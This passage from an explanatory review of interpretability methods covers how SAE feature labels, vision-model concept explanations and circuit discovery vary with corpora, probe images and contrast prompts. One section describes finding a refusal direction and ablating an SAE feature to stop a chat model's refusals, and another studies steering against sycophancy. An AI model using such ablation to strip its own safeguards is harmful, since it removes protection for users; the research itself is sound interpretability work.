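The study also divides the variation in scores among five sources: the corpus, the draw, the model that writes the label, the label's wording, and the SAE design. On Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% of the variation in simulation scores and 63% in purity, according to the appendix (the main text gives 59% and 67%). The Apertus figures are 47% and 62%. The corpus accounts for the largest share of the variation in detection scores, 60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus. Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, but the design accounts for 2% or less of the variation on Pythia and at most 15% on Apertus. The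 five shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out lasting differences between features.

### Why a stable average can mislead

A pipeline can look stable on average even when the scores of individual labels change between draws. If feature A's label scores 0.9 on one draw and 0.1 on the next, while feature B's does the opposite, the average is 0.5 both times. An investigator choosing the feature with the more trustworthy label would pick A after the first draw and B after the second.

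Detection showed a similar pattern. Its average score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora and between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, even though the ICCs were 0.15 and 0.18. The ICCs were low partly because the test is coarse. With ten activating and ten other passages, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, about the typical difference between two features on one draw. More test passages would probably raise the ICC.

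Simulation averages, by contrast, vary widely across draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia. With about 240 features, chance should move an average by only around 0.02, and the five draws rank in the same order on Apertus. The draws must therefore differ systematically, possibly because a shared random seed picked the same positions in every feature's list of 100 passages. The ICC for draws counts a shift shared across features as unreliability, which may partly explain the values near zero.

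The rankings weren't stable either, and a shared shift can't explain that, because it doesn't change which features rank highest. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best-scoring features between each pair of draws, dividing their Jaccard overlap by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation, the ratio was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, where 1 is chance level.

The labels changed less than the scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations, and the detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The score from a single draw is therefore weak evidence of whether a label is right.

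### Domain-specific features or noise?

A feature may score well on prose and badly on code because it represents something that occurs in prose but rarely in code. Its score should then change with the corpus, and the change doesn't show that the feature is unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this for corpora as different as Wikipedia and GitHub.

One Pythia feature got labels about bacteria and disease when the examples came from the three prose corpora, and a label about computer viruses when they came from code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. The feature probably represents infection in a broad sense, and each corpus shows part of that meaning. It's harder to find a common meaning for an Apertus feature whose labels described headings when the examples came from the Pile, the ends of phrases when they came from C4, the passive voice when they came from Wikipedia,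 and assembly language when they came from GitHub.

Van der Ben and colleagues use the Pile and C4 to separate specialisation from noise. They treat both as general web text, so a feature's domain shouldn't matter much, yet they report that reliability remains poor. They also report that the ten features with the best simulation scores on each corpus overlap at only 0.68 times the chance level on both models.

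The reasoning is good, but the published numbers support it only weakly. In the appendix, 0.68 is the average over all six pairs of corpora for simulation on Pythia, and the Apertus average is 0.97. The 0.68 can't describe the Pile and C4 alone, because with about 190 features to choose from, a single pair scores 0 if it shares no features and about 1.9 if it shares one. The appendix does show near-chance overlap across the four corpora in general, with a wide margin of error (0 to 2.63 on Pythia). Overlap was higher for detection, at 4.3 and 9.2 times chance, or roughly two and four shared features out of ten. The Pile also contains code and academic papers, which make it less similar to C4 than the argument requires.

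The repeated draws are stronger evidence because all five come from one corpus, so specialisation can't explain their differences. For simulation and purity, changing the draw lowered reliability at least as much as changing the corpus. A difference between two corpora is therefore weak evidence about a feature's domain unless it exceeds the difference between two draws from the same corpus. An investigator can check this by labelling and scoring the feature on several draws from each corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeated draws as a routine test, and advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between top features is less than twice what would be expected by chance.

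The samples were also small. Each corpus had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues searched. Of the 258 Pythia features active in the Pile sample, only 143 had ten activating passages, so many labels were based on fewer than ten. A larger corpus might well give steadier results, at least for rare features.

Even if a feature scores reliably, its meaning may not carry over to new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested Gemma 2 features that seemed to track whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to other datasets about the same concept.

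### The text that trained the SAE

So far, only the labels and scores have changed, but training the SAE on different text can change the features themselves.

The clearest example concerns refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. Researchers can find a *refusal direction* by averaging a model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both SAEs had the same size and settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens, but one used text from the Pile and the other used a million real chatbot conversations.

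The chat-trained SAE had a feature that was active mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the Pile-trained SAE seemed to represent harm more generally and was often active on words such as "bomb". It took more than 32 features from the Pile-trained SAE to rebuild the refusal direction more accurately than a single chat-trained feature did. Removing the chat-trained SAE's closest feature from the model's activations also stopped refusals more effectively than removing the Pile-trained SAE's closest feature. Both SAEs' exemplars came from the same chat data, so the labelling corpus can't explain the difference.

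Kissane and colleagues suggest the reason is that harmful *instructions* are rare in the Pile, although text about harm is common. An SAE with about 32,000 features gains little by using one of them for a rare concept. They also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen, from before its chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this task, at least, the training text mattered more than which version of the model the activations came from.

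They trained only one SAE per dataset and model, but SAEs differ even when trained on identical data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that when only the random seed changed, just 30% of the features in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B appeared in both versions. The random seed could therefore explain why one SAE has a given feature and another doesn't. This is a less likely explanation for the refusal result, because chat data also gave better results when the SAEs were trained on the earlier version of Qwen.

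The features an investigator would look at first can be the least likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five of the ten models they studied, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. In these five models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in activations, and each SAE rebuilds it from a different small set of features. When they removed that direction before training the SAEs and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of these models' top features reappeared.

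An SAE's features and their automatic label scores also depend on how much training data is used and how it is selected. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. But even the SAE trained on the least data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. When the researchers picked training activations for variety instead of at random, the features got better automatic label scores in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. A set of features with better labels can therefore be a less accurate account of what the model computes.

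In the refund case, an SAE trained on web pages might have no feature for a failed policy lookup, since web pages rarely contain a support tool's error messages. The investigator might instead find a broader feature for things going wrong, whose label scores well on every sample of examples, and build the explanation around it. Better examples would improve that label, but the investigator would probably need an SAE trained on conversations like the shop's to find a feature for the failed lookup.

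## Probe images and concept lists in explanations of vision models

A language model that labels features can propose any description, but researchers who study image classifiers have more often picked labels from a fixed list. They run the classifier on a probe dataset of images in which people have marked concepts such as "bed" or "grass", and look for listed concepts that correlate with its answers or with the activity of its neurons. The result can depend on the images, much as the labels for BERT's neuron 221 depended on the text, and also on the list.

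In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one classifier twice to see how much the probe dataset matters. The classifier, a small ResNet18 network, learned from the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Using three methods, they explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), two public collections with labelled objects and parts.

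### From labelled images to an explanation

The simplest method is a sparse logistic regression, which predicts the classifier's answer from the concepts that people marked in each image:

$$P(\text{answer is "bedroom"}) = \sigma(b + w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_m c_m)$$

Each *c* is 1 if the image contains that concept and 0 otherwise, each *w* is the concept's weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the weights, so most end up at zero. In one example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, a bed adds 4.2 to the sum and a sofa subtracts 1.3, so a photo with both gets 2.9 from the pair. Sky adds 1.3, since the weights measure correlation. The regression uses only the labels and the answers, and nothing from inside the network.

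Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, label single neurons instead. In this type of network, a neuron has a value at every position in the image, so there is a map of where it is active. The method counts a neuron as active where its value is among the top 0.5% of all its values on the probe dataset. It then compares the active region *M* with the region *L* that people marked for a concept, summed over the images:

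$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard overlap applied to pixels. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, the concept covers 200, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, as long as that IoU is above 0.04.

Unlike the BERT annotators, this method distinguishes neurons from random directions, at least in the network that Bau and colleagues tested. When they replaced the 256 neurons in one layer with random mixtures of them, the method detected 80% fewer distinct concepts.

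The third method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, along with some random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer, and the direction at right angles to its boundary becomes the concept vector *v*. For each zebra photo, with activation *a*, the method then computes how fast the network's zebra score *h* changes with a tiny step along *v*:

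$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \epsilon v) - h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score rises with each coordinate. If it is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so adding a little "stripes" raises the zebra score slightly. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photos with a positive *S*. Even two random sets of images produce a vector, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images. They keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

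### One classifier, two explanations

The table shows some of the results from Ramaswamy and colleagues. It lists the concepts with the largest weights for each answer, and the Network Dissection label and its IoU for each neuron.

| Explained | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| "Hockey arena" | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| "Corn field" | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
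| "Bedroom" | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Neuron 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| Neuron 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| Neuron 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |

Someone who had only the Pascal explanation might suspect that the classifier recognises hockey arenas by toys and roads, while someone who had only the ADE20k explanation would probably see nothing wrong with the classifier.

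About half of the 123 neurons that got a label from both datasets got very different ones (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). In the full list, seven of the neurons get the label "pool table" from ADE20k but seven different labels from Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV monitor. "Pool table" may be roughly what this method returns when ADE20k has no better match.

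These neurons may each respond to several things. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels. But IoU is a poor test of this because a rare concept can't score well. Suppose horses cover 0.01% of the image area in a dataset and a neuron is active on 0.5% of it. Even if the neuron is active on every horse, its IoU for horses can't exceed 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Neuron 239 could therefore respond to both horses and pool tables and still fail the test.

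For TCAV, the researchers compared the two concept vectors for each of 32 concepts. The vectors were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. Yet both sets of vectors classified well. The average AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, was 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal.

Two nearly unrelated directions can both detect rocks. Suppose that two coordinates of the activation are almost always equal in ordinary photos. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each use only one of those coordinates, so they sort photos equally well even though their cosine is 0. A low cosine therefore exaggerates how differently the two vectors classify images. But it matters a lot for TCAV, because the gradient can differ between the coordinates. With a gradient of (2, −1), a step along the first vector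 raises the class score and a step along the second lowers it. TCAV can thus produce opposite results about whether rocks make the network more confident, depending on which of two good rock detectors it uses.

Some of the difference between the vectors may also be due to chance. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) finds that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. An investigator can train several vectors on different samples from one dataset and check whether vectors from two datasets differ more than these do from each other.

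### Why the images matter

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the two datasets contain different mixes of images. The datasets differ, for example, in *base rates*, or how often each concept occurs. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The researchers fitted their explanations on 60% of each dataset, which gives about 730 dog photos from Pascal and 60 from ADE20k. A weight on "dog" can only improve predictions for photos that contain dogs. With 60 such photos, the improvement will rarely outweigh the penalty for adding a concept. "Dog" might therefore appear only in the Pascal explanation even if the classifier treats dogs identically in both datasets.

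In Network Dissection, a concept's base rate in the probe dataset limits its intersection over union (IoU), as in the horse example. The threshold for a neuron's top 0.5% of activation values also depends on the probe dataset, so the region counted as active in one photo can grow or shrink when the other photos change.

Images with the same label can also look different across datasets. Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. TCAV also uses images without the concept, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found in a study of skin cancer classification that the choice of these negative images could substantially change what a concept vector meant. The paper also describes *entangled* vectors, such as a "striped" vector that partly encodes "red".

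### A cause that isn't on the list

ADE20k and Pascal differ in both their images and their labels, so the hockey arena result can't show whether the images or the labels were responsible. Comparing the concept vectors comes closer to isolating the effect of the images, because both vectors in each pair have the same concept name.

An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose the furniture shop from the refund case also has a classifier that flags damage in photos of returned items. In its training photos, damaged items usually had a yellow warehouse sticker, and it now flags every photo with a sticker and no others. An investigator has 100 photos:

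| | Pallet in photo | No pallet |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker (flagged) | 40 | 10 |
| No sticker (not flagged) | 5 | 45 |

The investigator's list includes "pallet", "scratch" and "sofa", but not "sticker". The classifier flags 40 of the 45 photos with a pallet (89%) and 10 of the 55 without one (18%). An unpenalized regression on "pallet" alone gives it a weight of ln(40/5) − ln(10/45) ≈ 3.6, so the investigator concludes that the classifier mistakes pallets for damage. A thousand more photos from the same warehouse would only make the investigator more confident in that conclusion.

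Different images would only partly help. If each of the four combinations of sticker and pallet occurred 25 times, the classifier would flag half the photos with pallets and half of those without, and the weight on "pallet" would be zero. The investigator would know that pallets weren't the cause, but not what was. Adding "sticker" to the list would solve the problem with the original photos. But if stickers and pallets always appeared together, the investigator couldn't separate their effects even with both on the list.

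In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used ADE20k to label a neuron that seemed to respond to shop windows. ADE20k's concept list did not include shop windows, and the explanation used "trade name" and "brand name" instead. When they added the missing concepts and kept the same images, the new concepts appeared in the explanation and the IoU rose.

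They could add the right concept because they had guessed it from the photos. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when nobody guesses. They planted cues in training images, for example by adding a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, and confirmed that the trained networks relied on them. TCAV could detect a visible cue, such as the tag or a striped pattern, when the researchers tested for it by name, but it was less effective for a blurred background. In a study with 200 people, those who hadn't been told about possible cues couldn't detect them with any of the explanation methods. Only TCAV helped those who had been told, and only with visible cues.

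People struggle with long explanations, which limits how much a longer concept list can help. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues with 125 participants, people recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, and 57% when they had 32. An investigator can partly avoid this problem by searching a long list and showing people only the few concepts with the largest weights.

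### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising its fixtures, as explaining "bathroom" with "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests, because the fixtures are often harder to recognise than the room. They trained linear classifiers for the listed concepts on features from another ResNet18 and scored them with normalised average precision, a measure of ranking quality that corrects for base rates. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower" and 11.1% for "bathtub". The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a combined collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was larger with a dataset of bird photos, at 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

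They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and call this a necessary condition for a correct explanation. That seems too strong, because several weak detectors can combine into a good one. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms quite well from poor detectors of toilets, showers and baths. The comparison also favours the classes, since the scene classifier had a large training set and some concepts had little more than ten labelled images. Still, "screen door", another concept used to explain "bathroom", scored 9.6%, which is a good reason to doubt that the network relies on screen doors.

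### What a stability guarantee covers

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a concept's score on a probe dataset can be from its true value. If the score is accuracy (how often the neuron and the concept agree), the list has *m* concepts and the dataset has *n* images, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within

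$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, *r* is about 0.02. If the score is AUC, the *n* in this formula becomes *n*ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the concept's base rate. With the same numbers, the margin is 0.07 for a concept as common as dogs in Pascal and 0.33 for one as rare as dogs in ADE20k. Since chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, a margin of 0.33 guarantees very little.

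Yan and colleagues also propose a practical check. The investigator draws 100 new datasets from the original images, with repeats allowed, and uses each one to label the neuron, then collects the most common labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Under certain assumptions, Yan and colleagues can bound the probability that this set of labels contains the right concept.

The guarantee assumes that the right concept is on the list and that the images are independent draws from the distribution of interest. It therefore covers only sampling noise and doesn't remove the effect of the images or the list. With the shop's photos, "pallet" would rank first in nearly every run, because every redrawn dataset would contain the same association between pallets and stickers.

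### Training-like images or the failing ones

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. La Rosa and Gilpin provide good evidence for this. They used ADE20k to explain a classifier trained only on bird photos, and got labels such as "pool table" and "car". People rated the relevance of these explanations at 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.30 for explanations from bird photos and a concept list made for birds.

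Ramaswamy and colleagues also suggest a way to measure the mismatch. They kept their scene classifier's internal features and retrained only its last layer to reproduce the original classifier's answers on a probe dataset. The retrained classifier gave the same answer for 75.7% of images on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier and a matching set of bird photos, agreement was 89.3%.

The advice suits someone who wants to know how a classifier works on ordinary inputs, but it may not help an investigator whose problem occurs on unusual ones. Suppose the shop trained its damage classifier on studio photos, and the classifier now flags undamaged tables that customers photograph with a flash. If the studio photos contain no glare, "glare" has a base rate of zero and can't appear in any explanation based on them, even if it's on the concept list. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that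 an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset, so this investigator needs a probe dataset of images like the customers' photos.

If the classifier flagged all the failing photos, its answer never varies across them, so a regression on those photos alone has nothing to explain. The investigator also needs customers' photos that the classifier handled correctly, ideally of similar furniture in similar rooms, and some of them should contain glare. There may also be too few photos. With 200 photos and 1,000 concepts, Yan and colleagues' formula for accuracy gives a margin of 0.16. Cutting the list to 20 concepts only reduces the margin to 0.13, so adding photos would help much more than shortening the list.

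The original advice is better if the failing photos look like the training photos, or if the question is what a neuron does in general. When there's time for both, an explanation from training-like images can help show whether the classifier relies on the same cue in normal use.

### Open vocabularies and labels without images

Newer methods depend less on human labels, and some do not need a fixed list of concepts. CLIP-Dissect, which *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies to a newer type of vision network, takes unlabelled images and a list of words as separate inputs. It replaces human annotators with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The resulting label still depends on both the images and the list, but an investigator can easily change one and keep the other fixed to see which one changes the label.

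La Rosa and Gilpin's method removes the fixed list of concepts. A segmentation model marks any concept the user names, so adding "shop window" takes no manual annotation. The explanations still depend on the images, the concepts the user thinks of, and whether a person or a model marks them. When La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the human marks on ADE20k with the segmentation model's and kept the same images and concepts, only 56% of the labels for the highest activations stayed the same. One neuron's label changed from "CD player" to "video player", which is harmless, but the segmentation model also often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

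Describe-and-Dissect, the method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), generates candidate labels with general-purpose models and needs no concept list from the user. This removes the effect of the list, but the method still depends on the choice of probe images.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also replaces most of the probe images. A language model generates a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the method records how strongly they activate the neuron. The method then gives the scores to the language model, which generates a new concept, and the process runs for ten rounds. For one neuron, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, the final label was a newly generated one for 25% of neurons.

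This weakens both effects but removes neither completely. The search starts from the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and it missed a neuron for graduation clothes when the starting names were unrelated to them. The results also depend on the choice of generator instead of the choice of photos, and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect this to be a problem in specialised areas such as medical imaging. If the generator can't draw a concept properly, the method can't test it.

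In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) write labels for features without probe images or a concept list. They study SAE features in the vision network of models that also contain a language model. They give the model a blank white image, add one feature's direction to the activations, and ask the language model what it sees.

In one example, the images that most activated a feature led to a label about a bird on a branch, while steering produced a description of the branches. To measure this kind of error, the researchers took the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most and counted how many got an animal label from their top images but a background description from steering. This happened for 125 features when the images had heatmaps drawn over them (the paper gives 47.7% for one model, but 125 of 300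 is 41.7%), and for 23 or fewer when the inactive parts of the images were hidden instead. The 0% reported for steering seems to follow from the definition, since the steering descriptions determined which features counted as background.

Steering did worse on most other measures. One test generates pictures from a label and checks whether they activate the feature more than random photos do. In Google's Gemma 3, steering had an AUC of 0.675, compared with 0.723 to 0.791 for labels from top images. Combining the two methods gave 0.788 to 0.838, but also brought back most of the animal labels when the images had heatmaps. Even with steering alone, the explanation still depends on images, because the researchers trained the SAE on ImageNet, which affects which features there are to label.

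## How prompt wording and contrast prompts change the circuit that is found

The circuit researchers find depends on the prompts that show the behaviour and on the contrast prompts, much as an explanation of an image classifier depends on the probe images and the concept list.

Much of this research is on harmless behaviours, for which it is easy to produce thousands of examples. A common one is subject–verb agreement. A model should prefer singular verbs such as "is" after "The book on the table" and plural ones after "The books on the table".

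### From prompt pairs to a circuit

Methods differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Pair each prompt that shows the behaviour with a contrast prompt, and choose a number *M* that measures the behaviour. For agreement, *M* could be the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.
2. Score every connection by patching in its signal from the contrast run and recording how much *M* changes.
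3. Average each connection's score over all the pairs, as if they shared one mechanism.
4. Keep the connections with the largest average scores, ignoring the sign, and drop any that lead nowhere.
5. Check the circuit's faithfulness.

If *x* is the prompt that shows the behaviour and *x′* is its contrast, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(x) - M(x')}{M_{\text{model}}(x) - M(x')}$$

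For *M*<sub>circuit</sub>, the model runs on *x* while every connection outside the circuit keeps its signal from the contrast run. The numbers from the refund case give (3 − (−1))/(4 − (−1)) = 0.8.

The contrast prompt is used in steps 2 and 5, so it affects both which connections enter the circuit and how well the circuit scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a connection's importance is therefore not a fixed property. The exact importance scores they computed in GPT-2 small varied a lot between prompts for the same task.

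The cut-off in step 4 can turn small changes in scores into large changes in the circuit. Suppose an investigator keeps the top three of five connections:

| Connection | First sample of prompts | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The first sample gives a circuit with connections A, B and C, and the second gives one with A, D and E. No score changed by more than 0.03, but the circuits share only one of the five connections, a Jaccard overlap of 0.2.

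### Three kinds of variance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three ways in which results vary:

- *Resampling variance* means that the circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same source.
- *Rephrasing variance* means that the circuit changes when they reword the prompts.
- *Sample-wise variance* means that a single circuit is faithful on average but scores very differently from one prompt to the next.

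Some resampling variance comes from estimating the scores instead of computing them exactly. GPT-2 small has about 30,000 connections, and exact scoring needs a separate run for each, so researchers usually estimate the scores from gradients. Here, a gradient is the rate at which *M* rises as a signal grows. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves the input gradually from the contrast prompt to the main prompt, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the signal.

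The standard method goes wrong when the signal and the gradient change at different times. Suppose a signal rises by 0.5 in the first half of the move, while the gradient is 4, and by 2.5 in the second half, while the gradient is 0. The signal's real contribution is 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 2.5 = 2, but the standard method multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 3 × 2 = 6. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies at each step and then adds the results, which gives 2.

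In a comparison using four sets of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks, the circuits CEAP found in GPT-2 and Pythia models overlapped across sets at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more. So if an investigator gets a different circuit from a second sample of prompts, the difference may be due more to the scoring method than to the model.

### Templates for subject–verb agreement

Even with a better scoring method, the circuit found still varies with the wording of the prompt. A *template* is the fixed wording of a prompt, with slots for the parts that vary, as in "The [noun] from the [nouns]". Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts written from different templates, found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, and compared every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group, but there was almost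 no overlap between groups.

The templates suggest a possible reason why the groups separate, though this is only a guess. A linguist would classify both "The lamp from the shops" and "The teachers the parent" as agreement, but the two prompts plausibly need different computations. In the first, the model has to carry the number of "lamp" past another noun to the end of the prompt, where it chooses the verb. In the second, the noun that determines the verb is already the last word.

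Wu and colleagues argue that, because people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates, it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers the whole task, or to predict how changing a known circuit will affect prompts with unfamiliar wording.

The differences were less extreme on other tasks. In small models trained on code, the same researchers found that circuits from different templates had average overlaps of 0.21 to 0.45 on tasks such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Each circuit held about 5% of the connections, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03.

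Rewording a prompt can also have almost no effect on the circuit beyond that of resampling the data. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reworded prompts that ask a model to rate a text, for example by turning a question about how grammatical a sentence is into a request to rate it. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts had an overlap of 0.75, while circuits from two halves of the original data had an overlap of only 0.65 to 0.70. When the researchers also renamed the labels that mark the parts of the prompt, the overlap for one model and task was between 0.39 and 0.56, depending on how many connections they kept.

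"Rephrasing" can mean rewording the instruction while leaving the sentence being judged unchanged, or moving the word that matters, as the agreement templates do. An investigator therefore can't tell in advance how much a paraphrase will change the circuit. As with label scores on different corpora, the fair baseline is the difference between two samples of the same kind, which here are two sets of prompts with the same wording.

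### Why one prompt can score so badly

Circuit faithfulness can vary widely between prompts from the same template, even when each prompt has its own circuit. Wu and colleagues measure *unfaithfulness*, the distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is perfect. For one agreement template, most prompts scored close to 0, but one scored about 20.

They argue that such extreme scores are largely benign because the division in the formula produces them. Suppose a circuit's *M* is 0.05 too low on each of two prompts. For the first, the full model's *M* differs by 0.5 between the prompt and its contrast, so the unfaithfulness is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. For the second, it differs by only 0.01, so the same error gives an unfaithfulness of 0.05/0.01 = 5.

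The measurements support this. The worst scores mostly came from prompts where the denominator was close to zero, even though the error before division tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. Importance was also spread over more connections on the near-zero prompts, so a circuit of fixed size left out a larger share of it.

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the differences over all prompts before dividing. In the example, this gives (0.05 + 0.05)/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 0.2, whereas averaging the two separate scores gives 2.55. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a circuit whose output is too high on half the prompts and too low on the rest could look perfect.

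The argument seems right about the circuits, but an investigator shouldn't ignore these prompts. A denominator near zero means the model behaved almost identically on the failing prompt and its contrast. The contrast prompt didn't remove the failure, so it was probably a bad choice for that case.

### Changing only the contrast prompts

Researchers can test how much the contrast prompts matter by changing only those prompts and keeping the failing prompts fixed. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) did this in *CircuitSteer* with Google's Gemma-2-2B. They studied toxic continuations of web text and sycophancy, where the model answers a multiple-choice question by agreeing with a view the user has just expressed.

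Their circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features at four layers. Two features in neighbouring layers count as connected on a prompt if both are active and their directions are similar enough. Each connection then gets a score:

$$S = P(\text{connection} \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(\text{connection} \mid \text{contrast prompts})$$

If a connection appears in 60% of the toxic prompts and 55% of the contrast prompts, it scores 0.05. With a different set of contrast prompts, where it appears in only 10%, it would score 0.5 and probably be included in the circuit, even though the toxic prompts are the same.

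The method keeps up to 30 connections and averages the directions of their features at each layer into a *steering vector*. Adding or subtracting this vector while the model writes makes the behaviour more or less common. The table compares each new circuit with the original. The last column shows how much steering lowered the behaviour's average score, a probability of toxicity or of a sycophantic answer.

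| Behaviour | Contrast prompts | Overlap of connections | Cosine of steering vectors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | new sample, same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity | Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | general web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | new sample, same source | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
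| Sycophancy | Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| Sycophancy | general web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using web text as the contrast replaced nearly all the circuit's connections, but steering still worked. For sycophancy, the circuits found with Wikipedia and web text shared no connections with the original, and steering with them didn't work at all. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the prompt format. The sycophancy prompts are all multiple-choice questions and ordinary text isn't, so the score can't separate features for sycophancy from features for multiple-choice questions.

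Prompt format can't be the whole explanation. A new sample of contrast prompts from the same source had the right format, but the reduction fell from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 that the researchers treat as noise in their main experiments. When they resampled both the target and contrast prompts, however, the reduction was 0.073. The sycophancy circuit may be fragile, but testing two behaviours in one model is not enough to tell which other behaviours have the same problem.

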